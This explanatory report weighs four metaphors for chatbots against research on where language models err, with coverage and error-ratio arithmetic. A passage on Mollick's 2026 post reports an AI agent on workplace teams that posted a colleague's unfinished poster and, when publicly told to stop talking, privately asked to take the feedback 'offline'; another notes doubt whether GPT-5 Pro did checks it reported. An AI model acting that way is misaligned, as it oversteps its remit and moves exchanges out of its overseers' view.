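# Intern, autocomplete, role-player or alien: which metaphor best predicts chatbot errors?

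## What a metaphor for a chatbot has to do

A language model is a program that developers train first to predict text and then to answer questions, reason and act. A chatbot is a language model in a chat interface. People often explain chatbots by comparing them to something more familiar, and four comparisons are common. The eager intern is a fast, well-read junior colleague who wants to please, needs a proper briefing and sometimes gets things wrong. Autocomplete, or the "stochastic parrot", is a device that strings likely words together without regard to their meaning. The role-player is an actor who can play any number of characters, including the helpful assistant. The alien is an intelligence whose strengths and weaknesses differ from those of humans.

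When asked for their own metaphor for AI, most people choose none of these four. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked a representative sample of Americans what AI is like, and sorted most of the nearly 12,000 answers into 20 groups. Tools and brains were the most common, at 10% each. Search engines had 9%, and assistants or employees, the group closest to the intern, had 8%. Autocomplete, actors and aliens did not form groups of their own. The answers date from May 2023 to August 2024 and concern AI in general, so they are a poor guide to what chatbot users think today. But the metaphors people chose correlated with how much they trusted AI and how willing they were to use it.

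It is hard to do without some metaphor for a chatbot, because it accepts any request a person can type and nobody, including its developers, can test them all. Success on a hard task also doesn't guarantee success on an easy one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which used evidence published before December 2025, called the abilities of such systems "jagged" because they do very well on difficult benchmarks but can still fail at some basic tasks. It also warned that tests before release do not reliably predict how a system performs in real use. Memorising a list of known failures is not much help either, because the list goes out of date. The report included mathematics that requires novel insight among the things AI could not do, but proofs found by AI made that entry out of date before the end of the year.

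*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the misplaced trust in language models to extrapolation. People see a model compose a poem and assume it can manage simple arithmetic. *Assistant, Parrot, or Colonizing Loudspeaker?* (Gupta, Atef and colleagues, 2024) retells a case from May 2023, in which a teacher at Texas A&M University pasted his students' work into ChatGPT and asked whether the chatbot had written it. ChatGPT answered yes, as it also did for passages from *Crime and Punishment*. The teacher failed several final-year students, who could not graduate. Gupta and colleagues suggest that he seems to have imagined ChatGPT as someone who could remember their own writing. At that time, ChatGPT had no access to its past outputs and no method for recognising machine-written text.

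### How a chatbot is made

A language model reads and produces tokens, which are chunks of text, often a word or part of one. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text. At each point the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the actual next token more probable. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, which is about 0.1 if that probability was 90% and about 4.6 if it was 1%. Developers don't write rules of grammar or facts about geography into the program, so the model has to learn from the text whatever it needs to predict well.

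To write an answer, the program uses the probabilities to choose one token, adds it to the text, and repeats. It can always take the most likely token or draw partly at random. With random draws, the same question may get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next, so one bad reply is weak evidence of how often the model fails. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against confusing the probabilities a model has learned with any particular sample from them.

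Pretraining alone produces a model that continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent. Developers show the model examples of instructions with good responses. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others, based either on the preferences of human raters or on whether a checker can confirm the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Many models now also learn to write out intermediate steps before a final answer. Post-training changes the same weights that pretraining set, and Lin lists as a misconception the idea that it is a polite filter over an unchanged text predictor. It also helps to give a chatbot its usual persona, the character whose manner and beliefs its replies express.

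Users interact with a model inside a product, which may let the model search the web, run code or open files. The model writes a request to use a tool, the software carries it out, and the result is added to the text the model is continuing. With a code tool, a model can compute a long multiplication that it might otherwise get wrong. The model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, so it relies on what it learned in training and the text it is given, although some products also store notes about the user and add them to that text later. Two chatbots built on the same model can therefore fail on different tasks, and the Texas teacher's question might get a better answer from a product that keeps its old conversations.

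### Three ways to predict a machine

A mental model is a person's idea of how a system behaves, which they use to predict what it will do. It may be incomplete or even unconscious. Someone who turns a thermostat up to 30 degrees to heat the room faster has a mental model that is wrong for most thermostats.

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) distinguishes three ways an opponent could predict a chess computer's moves. An opponent who takes the physical stance traces the machine's electrical state through the laws of physics, which is possible only in principle. An opponent who takes the design stance asks what the program instructs the computer to do and assumes that it works as designed. An opponent who takes the intentional stance treats the computer as a rational player that has certain information and wants to win, then works out the best move and expects that one. Dennett thought this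 was the only practical way to play against the best programs of 1971, which were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design.

Each stance fails in some situations, and those failures matter more than its successes to someone trying to foresee errors. Design-stance predictions fail when the machine breaks. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) uses the example of an alarm clock. Anyone can tell from the dial when it will ring, but not what it will do when filled with liquid helium. Intentional-stance predictions can anticipate some errors, since a rational player with false information will make a predictable mistake. They fail where the design is weak, because they assume the design is good.

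The metaphors for chatbots inherit these limits. The intern metaphor is a form of person framing, which describes the model as someone with knowledge, aims and habits, and it encourages the intentional stance. A user who takes that stance should foresee errors caused by a poor briefing or a missing document, but has little reason to expect errors caused by the way the model receives text as tokens. Autocomplete is a form of mechanistic framing, which describes the model by how it was built and how it produces text. It encourages the design stance, and in principle it should help users predict the errors that the intern metaphor misses. But engineers wrote the training procedure, not the rules the model ended up with, so a user who knows how pretraining works still knows only part of the design. The role-player and the alien mix the stances. A user can predict a role-player's lines from the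 beliefs of its character, but has no account of an alien's beliefs to predict from.

### A precedent from electricity

Psychologists can test whether a metaphor changes people's predictions or only their vocabulary. Gentner and Gentner (1983) did so with electric circuits in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*. Beginners often think of current either as water in pipes or as a crowd pushing through passages. Both pictures imply that more force means more flow and more obstruction means less, but they lead to different predictions when a circuit has two batteries or two resistors (components that impede current).

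Picturing electricity as water should help people reason about batteries. Stacking one water tank on another doubles the height of the water and therefore the pressure, while placing the tanks side by side changes neither, and battery voltage behaves the same way. The water picture tends to mislead people about resistors, because two narrow pipes look like two obstacles however they are arranged. In the crowd picture, a resistor is a gate. Two gates in a row slow everybody down, but two gates side by side let twice as many people through, and current does rise when a second resistor is placed alongside the first.

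In their first experiment, Gentner and Gentner gave such problems to 36 students who knew little physics, then asked how they had thought about them. The analysis included only the 15 who had used one picture throughout, seven with water and eight with crowds. As predicted, the water group did better on batteries than on resistors, and the crowd group did the reverse (F(1,13) = 4.53, p < .05). The sample was small, and the students had chosen their own pictures, so some other difference between the groups might account for part of the result.

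In the second experiment, eighteen students each read an assigned one-page explanation of electricity in terms of a pump, a water tank, or mice running through gates while a loudspeaker shouted encouragement. Asked about two resistors side by side, the mouse group said in 93% of answers that the current would be at least as large as with one resistor, compared with 63% for the two water groups combined. This scoring was lenient, since the correct answer is that the current is larger. On a separate task with the strict criterion, the mouse group scored 71%, compared with 50% for the pump group and 40% for the tank group, but chance could explain those differences.

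The prediction about batteries failed. Students who had learned the tank picture did no better than the others on questions about batteries side by side. Gentner and Gentner found that these students did not understand tanks, and answered only 35% of the questions about water flow correctly. People can carry over from a metaphor only what they already know about the familiar thing. This favours the intern metaphor, because nearly everyone has worked with other people, and seems to count against the alien metaphor, because nobody has any experience with aliens.

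### Coverage and error ratio

People want different things from a metaphor. In *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026), the design researchers So, Cheng and Murthy want chatbot interfaces to show the human labour, data and energy behind a model, and to signal where it may fail. A user deciding which answers to check needs that last signal, so a useful metaphor identifies in advance tasks on which the model fails more often than on others.

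Two measures that Stringham and colleagues proposed make this exact. Take a set of questions and the group of them that a user, guided by a metaphor, marks as risky:

- coverage = wrong answers in the group ÷ all the model's wrong answers
- error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. A user with some metaphor in mind flags 60 of the answers, and 30 of those turn out to be wrong. Coverage is 30/100, or 0.30. The error ratio is 30/30, or 1.0, so a flagged answer is as likely to be wrong as right. Over the whole set the error ratio is 100/900, or about 0.11, so flagged answers are much more likely than average to be wrong, but the user misses 70 errors.

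Either number is easy to push up alone, as some other ways of flagging the same 1,000 questions show.

| What the user flags | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 questions, guided by the metaphor | 30 | 30 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| 60 questions at random (on average) | 6 | 54 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Every question | 100 | 900 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| One narrow type, 4 questions | 3 | 1 | 0.03 | 3.0 |

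"Never trust it" covers every error but doesn't help a user decide what to check first. A warning about one odd type of puzzle can be right nearly every time and still miss almost every error. How high the error ratio must be depends on the stakes. At 0.33, one flagged answer in four is wrong, which may be tolerable in a list of film recommendations but not in a diagnosis. Metaphors add a complication because a person decides which answers to flag, and two people who both imagine an intern may imagine different interns. A fair test therefore needs either many people or a fixed rule for what the metaphor implies.

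### Forecasts, hindsight and truth

A metaphor helps predict chatbot errors only if someone using it can mark the risky questions before seeing the answers, and leave most of the safe ones unmarked. Suppose a chatbot cites a court case that does not exist. Someone who thinks of it as autocomplete can say that it produced likely-looking words. Others can say that the intern did not like to admit ignorance, that the role-player was playing a confident lawyer, or that alien minds are strange. All of these explanations fit, but they would have fitted a different error about as well. Dennett makes the general point with a lectern. We could suppose that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and so predict that it will stay put. But anyone could have predicted that without the belief and desire, which were chosen to fit.

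A metaphor can also forecast well without being true. The students who pictured electric current as a crowd of mice did better on parallel resistors. Dennett argued in 1971 that a chess player makes the same predictions whether the computer has real beliefs or only an "information-store" that the player calls beliefs. He later held that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs, but a user checking answers doesn't need to settle that question. A true description can also lead to poor forecasts. Lin grants that pretraining teaches models to predict the next token, but objects to treating this as a complete account because people who do so tend to dismiss what a system can do once it has tools. They may well expect an error in a long multiplication that the model is about to hand over to a calculator.

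## The intern: treating the model like a person

Since 2023, Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School, has recommended thinking of AI as a person, although he has changed his mind about which kind of person to imagine. In *On-boarding your AI Intern*, a post from that year on his newsletter One Useful Thing, he wrote that this is better than thinking of AI as software, even though it isn't a person. He said that several billion people had just acquired free interns that "work infinitely fast and sometimes lie to make you happy".

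A manager with a new intern has to find out what the intern is good at, explain each job and check the results. Mollick advised chatbot users to do the same. He told them to try the chatbot on every part of their work for at least five to ten hours, tell it what role to play and for whom, and check nearly everything they delegate. He also told them to "treat errors from the AI like you would a person" by pointing out the mistake, asking for something better and seeing whether the instructions had left something out.

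The case for this advice is that people tend to use chatbots badly without it. Mollick's students asked chatbots that had no internet access for specific facts, gave them too little context, and gave up at the first invented citation. Someone who expects a chatbot to be like a flawed but useful newcomer has less reason to give up. In *Getting started with AI* (2024), Mollick described a study in which doctors using GPT-4 diagnosed no better than doctors without it, while ChatGPT alone beat both groups. He thought that some doctors had overruled the model when it was right. Most had also treated it as a search engine and asked narrow questions, and only a few realised that they could paste in the whole case history, which they would have given to a colleague they were consulting.

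By March 2024 Mollick was telling people to think of AI "like an alien person rather than a human-built machine", as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. He recommended the analogy because it made AI easiest to work with, but conceded that it was risky and said that current AI had no consciousness, emotions or sense of self. In the same year he told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's publication, "Treat it like a person and you're 90% of the way there", while warning that AI was still a software process.

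All of this is advice about getting good work out of a chatbot, and in 2023 Mollick called the intern a very loose analogy. This report uses the analogy for a harder task, identifying which answers a user should distrust.

### What an intern would get wrong

Thinking of a chatbot as an intern makes some common errors easy to foresee. An intern who gets a one-line request has to guess its purpose, so the result will be generic. Mollick's example is a request for a report on the pros and cons of remote learning. The user may want a report that could persuade the dean of a Midwestern business school to fund a particular programme, but hasn't told the intern that. Interns are also inexperienced, so their first drafts may be naive, and they may not know which of their skills are useful. Mollick asked chatbots what they could do for him and found that their answers could be naive or contain mistakes.

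An eager intern might also bluff instead of admitting ignorance. A user who thinks of the model as an intern is prepared for invented quotations and citations, and has reason to check any specific fact they did not supply themselves.

In each of these cases a person in the same position might fail too. The intern metaphor is worse at predicting errors that a person would not make, such as failing at something any intern can do. In Sana Labs' 2026 interview *Ethan Mollick*, the interviewer pointed out that models could already win gold in mathematical Olympiads by the time OpenAI could finally say that ChatGPT correctly counted the three r's in "strawberry". An employer would not think to check whether an Olympiad medallist could count the letters in a word.

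Memory is another difference. An intern corrected on Monday should do better on Tuesday, but a chatbot may not unless the correction is still in the text it receives. Even promoters of the intern analogy can get this wrong. In a summary of Mollick's advice, Microsoft told users to point out errors so that the AI "can learn and improve". The Texas teacher seems to have made a similar assumption.

The last of these differences may be the most dangerous. An intern who is struggling with a task often hesitates, asks for help or hands in visibly thin work, and managers learn to notice these signs. A chatbot's wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one, so a user who relies on such signs may see none.

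Treating the model like a person has also produced forecasts that went out of date. The Microsoft summary described generative AI as good at things people do well, such as writing, and as struggling with work usually left to computers, such as advanced mathematics. That was reasonable advice for early chatbots, but in November 2026 a mathematician working with an Anthropic model proved the Riemann hypothesis.

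### Coworkers, wizards and teammates

Mollick withdrew the intern analogy in November 2024, in the same post that described the doctors. He thought it had led people to use AI in very constrained ways, since the best models of the time were "likely much better than any intern you would hire, but also weirder". He suggested thinking of AI instead as an infinitely patient new coworker who forgets everything between conversations and comes highly recommended, but whose actual abilities are unclear. He said that being new and being a coworker were the human parts of the analogy, while the patience and forgetting were "very alien".

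Mollick said he made the change because people were getting too little out of AI, but it also improved the forecasts. A user who pictures the forgetful coworker will expect to repeat yesterday's correction, and one who remembers that the coworker's abilities are unclear may test the model before relying on it. However, nobody has worked with a colleague who forgets everything overnight, so the user has only Mollick's description to go on for that part and for any further exception he might add.

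By September 2025 Mollick was comparing AI to a wizard instead. In *On Working with Wizards* he described giving GPT-5 Pro, then OpenAI's most capable model, an academic paper that had taken him over a year to write. In under ten minutes it produced a detailed critique that identified a small error involving two tables, which no reader had noticed. Mollick confirmed the error, but he couldn't tell how the model had found it or whether it had really done the other checks it reported. Since users could no longer follow the process, he advised them to judge whether the output was good enough for their purpose. He wrote that there were many tasks on which the AI would fail, and added, "Who knows with wizards?" The wizard metaphor describes his experience well but is nearly useless for predicting errors.

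Mollick's *Management as AI superpower* (January 2026) describes students on an executive MBA course who used AI agents to build prototypes of new businesses in four days, though few had ever programmed. Mollick attributed their success to their experience of defining a job and recognising bad work. He also found that documents people already use to hand over work make good prompts, such as a film director's shot list or the US Marines' five-paragraph orders. The class had no comparison group of students without management experience, so it is weak evidence that this experience made the difference.

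The same post explains when delegation is worthwhile. Suppose a user gives every task of some kind to the AI, checks the result, and does the work personally if it isn't good enough. Then, on average:

hours saved = probability of success × hours the task takes a person − hours spent prompting, waiting and checking

Mollick used figures from a test in which GPT-5.2 tied or beat human experts 72% of the time, on tasks that took the experts about seven hours. Multiplying 0.72 by seven gives an expected saving of about five hours, before subtracting the time spent on prompting and checking. He put the net saving at three hours, which implies about two hours for those steps. Management skills can raise the probability of success through a better brief, and expertise can shorten the checking. But the calculation needs a probability of success for the task at hand. The 72% average doesn't provide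 that or identify which results will fall short, and Mollick acknowledged that users don't reliably know what AI will be good or bad at on complex tasks.

In *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence* (June 2026), Mollick wrote that his 2024 book had described a world of chatbots in which people and AI worked back and forth. His most recent advice, in *The Organizational AI Gap* (November 30, 2026), concerns AI that joins a whole team. He argues that models can be very good at the stated task and still miss the social rules around it. He describes a study in which Google researchers gave an AI agent its own account and a colleague's access on more than 20 teams for five months. The agent got a lot of work done, but it also bothered senior people with minor problems and posted a link to an unfinished poster before the poster's owner was ready to show it to anyone. When an engineering lead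 told the agent in front of the team to stop talking, it replied with a private message asking to take such feedback "offline".

Mollick thinks a person would not have made the poster or sent the messages to senior staff, because people are attuned to hierarchy. But an intern in their first week might well do both, so the metaphor's prediction depends on which person the user imagines. Mollick now warns against applying human expectations to something that "does not reliably behave like a human colleague". He still considers the AI teammate one way to organise work, alongside others that treat AI as shared infrastructure.

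### Do models make human mistakes?

The intern metaphor would deserve more confidence if models tended to fail on the same problems as people. They might, because pretraining teaches a model to predict text written by people, including their mistakes. Some of the best evidence comes from content effects, in which people reason better or worse about a problem when its subject changes but its logic does not.

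The argument that all students read, some readers write essays, and therefore some students write essays is invalid, because the readers who write essays might not be students. Many people accept it anyway. They are much less likely to accept the argument if "write essays" is replaced with "are professors", which makes the conclusion that some students are professors, although the logic is identical. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave new problems of this kind to people and to several language models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2 in the paper's later revision. People and all the models judged arguments more accurately when the logically correct answer agreed with everyday knowledge of the world. Their main mistake was to accept a believable conclusion that did not follow.

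The researchers also used the Wason selection task, in which people must choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. In one version, the cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. Most people correctly choose D but then tend to choose 3 instead of 7, which would break the rule if it had a D on its back. People do better when the rule is realistic, such as one about who may drink alcohol. Realistic rules also helped the models, clearly in three and less certainly in the other two. On a much simpler inference task, people and models were both accurate, and the content did not significantly affect their accuracy.

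The most useful result for predicting errors is that even among syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion) of the same type, those that people more often got wrong were also harder for the models (t(345) = 4.98, p < 0.001). A user's sense of which arguments are tricky should therefore have helped somewhat in predicting these models' errors. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites later work that extended content effects to other rules of logic, and notes that what causes these effects in the models remains poorly understood.

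However, these models are now outdated. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 newer ones on 160 syllogisms. They measured belief bias as accuracy on arguments where logic and plausibility agree, minus accuracy where the two conflict. Twelve models showed some bias, and the average was 10.8 percentage points. It reached 46.9 points in Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B but was 1.4 points in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

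The large figures probably make these models look more human than they are. Half of the arguments used nonsense words, and Poddar and colleagues grouped them with the unbelievable ones. As a result, most arguments in the "agree" group are invalid and most in the "conflict" group are valid. By the paper's counts, a program that answered "invalid" every time would show a bias of about 52 points without considering plausibility. Llama 3.2 3B came close to this, accepting only 16% of the valid arguments.

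At the other end, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right almost every time when logic and plausibility agreed, and 98.6% of the time when they conflicted. A user who flagged every conflict would have caught almost all its errors, so coverage would be close to 1.00. But the flagged answers would include about 70 right ones for each wrong one, an error ratio of about 0.014, so human-like bias was no longer much use for deciding which of its syllogisms to check.

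A much larger study suggests that the training that makes models useful also makes them less like people. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. They showed language models the transcripts and scored each model on the probability it gave to what the participant did next, using the same logarithmic penalty as in pretraining. They compared pretrained models with their post-trained versions in three open-weight model families.

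The post-trained versions predicted people less well in almost every comparison. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. In Alibaba's Qwen models, the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the versions straight from pretraining got better at predicting people. The gap was largest in experiments on reasoning and on how people process language. Binz and colleagues suggest that pretraining captures human shortcuts and biases, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. But post-training can also make a model better at predicting people. One model trained further on data from such experiments improved by 0.28 standard deviations on new tasks.

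The gaps are small, since psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect, and the study did not include the closed models behind the most popular chatbots. It also measured how well models predict people's choices, not where they go wrong in their own answers. A model could become less human simply by making fewer human mistakes. Still, the result fits poorly with the intern analogy, because the post-training that gives a chatbot its helpful, intern-like manner also appears to make its behaviour less like a person's. Its prose may change too. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes a shift away from ordinary human text.

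### Supervising something like a person

Critics of person framing worry that it makes people trust chatbots too much. Commoncog's *A Vaccine for Anthropomorphism of AI* describes a father who is a genius with engines but treated ChatGPT as far more than a tool. He took its political opinions seriously and asked it for directions from an airport to a rented flat, which his son thought it could not get right. This is one family's story, but SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026) reports research in which managers scrutinised AI "employees" less than AI tools.

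Defenders can reply that treating a model like a person doesn't mean believing what it says. People already know how to supervise other people, and most employers don't let an intern send out a contract that nobody has checked. Mollick makes this case in a 2026 post on management, saying that many people already have the skills to work with AI agents or can learn them. Fortune (2025) published similar advice to brief a model as clearly as "a smart junior hire" but not to let it work unsupervised on unfamiliar tasks. The essay *AI & Humans* (2026) adds that management techniques may carry over because developers shaped these systems with human feedback, even if the systems are not inherently like people.

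Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, has proposed a version of this that requires much less trust. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026) notes that engineers can trace the behaviour of traditional software to particular code but cannot do the same for a model. He wants companies to treat models as they treat powerful insiders, because any capable actor with access to important systems "can make mistakes or be compromised". Companies already give such people an identity, limit their privileges and log what they do. He adds that no model should be solely responsible for verifying its own work, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

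An insider is a better comparison than an intern for a model that can move money or delete files, though it doesn't predict which errors the model will make. A limit on what the model may delete works equally well whether a bad command comes from a missing instruction, a misread token or an attacker. But such a limit doesn't help someone decide whether to check a chatbot's answer about a drug dose.

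The defenders' reply is therefore strongest for rules that apply to all work, such as reading every contract before it goes out. It is weaker when there is too much to check, because supervisors then choose what to check partly by judging the person. They check more carefully when someone seems unsure, and less carefully on simple jobs once that person has done difficult ones well. With a chatbot, both habits can lead them to leave wrong answers unchecked.

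## Autocomplete and the stochastic parrot

A phone keyboard that suggests the next word doesn't seem confident or unsure, so someone who thinks of a chatbot as a much larger version of it has less reason to mistake a fluent answer for a careful one. Supervising a chatbot like a colleague encourages that mistake. The comparison with autocomplete is also partly literal, since pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token. But "it's only autocomplete" can mean that a chatbot makes a particular kind of error, a claim that has produced some of the best forecasts of chatbot errors, or that there are things it will never do, which has produced some of the worst.

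### Parrots and photocopies

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). "Stochastic" means involving chance. The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on how likely they are to combine but "without any reference to meaning".

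"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" appeared more than a year before ChatGPT, and its main purpose was not to forecast wrong answers. Much of it concerns the energy used in training, the prejudices in web text, and the research effort that goes into beating tests of language understanding. Its argument about meaning is largely about readers, who can't help imagining that somebody meant the fluent text in front of them. Bender and colleagues recall a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. Readers who knew only Hebrew had no way to notice the error. The lesson that fluency is no evidence of accuracy is sound, but it applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help a user choose which to check. Lin points out that "stochastic parrots" was shorthand for this whole critique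 before people started using it as a general theory of language models.

*ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023), offers a comparison with more specific consequences. It begins with a Xerox photocopier at a German construction company. In 2013 the machine copied a house plan with three rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, and the copy labelled all three as 14.13. To save space, the photocopier had stored a single patch for parts of the image that looked similar and reused it for all of them. The wrong numbers were sharp, so nothing on the page looked like a bad copy.

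A JPEG is an image file that saves space by discarding detail. Chiang argued that ChatGPT similarly keeps the gist of the web in a much smaller space and fills the gaps with plausible text. On this view, a chatbot should paraphrase well, be unreliable about exact wording, and invent details that look just like real ones. A user might therefore check figures and quotations first, especially on obscure subjects, which appear less often in the training text.

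A blog post, *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), objected that chatbots compress text differently from a JPEG. Training removes the randomness from human writing, much as a factory removes the water from orange juice, and the chatbot adds new randomness when it writes. Randomly added details should vary between answers, so asking the same question twice may expose some of them. The JPEG comparison doesn't suggest this check, because a blurry photograph has the same flaws each time someone opens it.

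### Why common answers win

Invention is only one of the errors to expect from a text predictor. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, worked out others from the training task and then tested them on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. (Autoregression is the prediction of each piece of text from what came before it.) Their main argument uses Bayes' rule:

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

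The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the question, and the second measures how common the answer is as text. When only one answer fits, the second factor should make no difference. Decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, is one such task. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly doesn't rule out every wrong answer, so more common answers have an advantage.

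Suppose a coded sentence ends with the words "a bridge of their owl". Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the coded letters favour "owl" over "own" by 20 to 1, but that "own" is 1,000 times as common in that position. The model's odds will then be 50 to 1 in favour of "own". If better training strengthens the evidence from the letters to 100,000 to 1, the odds become 100 to 1 in favour of "owl". So the pull towards common text should weaken as a model masters a task, and last longest on tasks that are hard for it. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should look as if the models did this calculation, not that they literally carry it out.

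For the test, the researchers took 100 sentences from an online news service. They made a second set by replacing some of the words with unlikely ones of the same length, and a third by shuffling the words of the second. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" They encoded all the sentences by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet and asked the models to decode them. GPT-4 got 51% of the ordinary sentences right and 13% of the shuffled ones. The encoded sentences were about equally improbable in all three sets, so the difference in accuracy came from how probable the decoded sentences were.

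Another experiment tested which wrong answers the models would give. The researchers replaced one word in each ordinary sentence with a similar but implausible one. Both models restored the original, likelier word more often than they gave the implausible one, which was the correct answer. GPT-4 wrote "own" for "owl" and turned "a very beige responsibility" into "a very big responsibility". With rarely used shifts, its output had almost nothing to do with the coded text and was sometimes a famous quotation, such as the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy.

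The same reasoning applies to tasks. A model has seen more examples of common tasks, so it should do them better than rare ones of equal difficulty. These are GPT-4's scores in 2023:

| Common version | Correct | Rare version | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 3 | 76% | Decode a shift of 2 | 2% |
| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |
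| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |

A shift of 3 is common because Julius Caesar used it, and the first sum in the last row converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Sorting numbers served as a control. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as its reverse, but it mentions ascending and descending numerical order about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in both directions, at 82% and 80%.

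The intern metaphor does not predict these gaps. An intern who can decode shifts of 1 and 3 can also decode a shift of 2, but GPT-4 scored 82% on a shift of 1, 76% on a shift of 3 and 2% on a shift of 2.

The autocomplete metaphor also predicts sensitivity to wording, because two questions with the same meaning are different strings, and one may resemble the training text more closely. Ideas from the instructions can also appear in the answer, since the model receives the instructions and the material to work on as one text. Asked to decode a sentence about a decision influenced by the political climate, GPT-4 wrote, "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time."

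McCoy and colleagues chose tasks they expected the models to struggle with, and mostly asked for the answer outright, though they knew that working step by step would help. They claim that some questions are harder than others for a language model, but explicitly do not claim that models can't do the hard ones.

We can use the cipher result to score the picture by coverage and error ratio. Given 100 ordinary and 100 shuffled sentences, GPT-4 would get 49 of the ordinary ones and 87 of the shuffled ones wrong. A user who flagged all the shuffled sentences would catch 87 of the 136 errors, a coverage of 0.64. The flagged sentences would include 87 wrong answers and 13 right ones, an error ratio of 6.7, compared with 2.1 for the whole set.

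Outside an experiment, however, a person who needs a message decoded doesn't know beforehand that it will be strange. So the warning about unlikely answers is useful mainly when the user already has the odd text, such as an unusual surname to copy or a passage with deliberate misspellings to proofread. Users can more easily notice that a task is an unusual variant of a familiar one.

### The same test on a reasoning model

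Models trained to work through a problem before answering were the obvious challenge to these results. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a September 2024 preview version of o1, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason in steps.

The warning about rare tasks became much less useful. The model formed acronyms from second letters with 99.9% accuracy, against 100% for first letters. A gap between common and rare tasks reappeared only when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking the model to sort words that all began with the letter i. But the model still made more errors when the right answer was unlikely. On the cipher, its accuracy was 47% for the least likely sentences and 92% for the most likely. It also generated more hidden reasoning tokens for the less likely sentences.

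With 100 sentences of each kind, a user who flagged the unlikely ones would now catch 53 of 61 errors, raising coverage from 0.64 to 0.87. The ratio of errors to correct answers among the flagged sentences falls to 53/47, or 1.1, which is still well above the 0.44 for the whole set. The better model made far fewer errors, but a larger share of them were in the unlikely sentences, where the autocomplete picture predicts errors. We would expect this from the owl example, although two models and one cipher are limited evidence.

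Later tests by other researchers support this. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) tested GPT-4o in December 2024 on shift ciphers that hid either English words or nonsense words. With a shift of 3, it decoded all 25 English texts but only 28% of the nonsense. With a shift of 9, it decoded 68% of the English and 32% of the nonsense. The rarer shift therefore lowered its accuracy on English but not on nonsense. Part of the gap between English and nonsense may come from tokenization, because nonsense words break into less familiar tokens.

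In *CipherBank* (2025), DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, averaged 58% across nine ciphers, compared with 18% for the same company's ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3. Models in the study generally decoded familiar material, such as lines from Shakespeare, better than text resembling private records. They tended to fit fragments to plausible phrases instead of following the cipher's rule.

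None of these studies covers the models of late 2026, so it is unclear how much of the effect remains. In many products it may no longer matter for ciphers, because a chatbot that can run code can decode them with a short program. McCoy and colleagues suggested in 2024 that running code might overcome the problem.

### What a text-only system was not supposed to do

The picture has a much worse record when people use it to say what a model cannot do. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn meaning, by which they meant the link between words and something outside language. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

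They imagined an octopus that is brilliant at statistics but has never seen anything on land. It taps an undersea telegraph cable between two stranded English speakers, and after long practice it cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It handles small talk well. But when the other person sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only reply with something like "Cool idea, great job!" When she writes that a bear is chasing her and she has only sticks, it can't help her.

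Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. One of its suggestions was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also had it complete "Three plus five equals" five times, and it never produced eight. They argued that the task was beyond GPT-2 and "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

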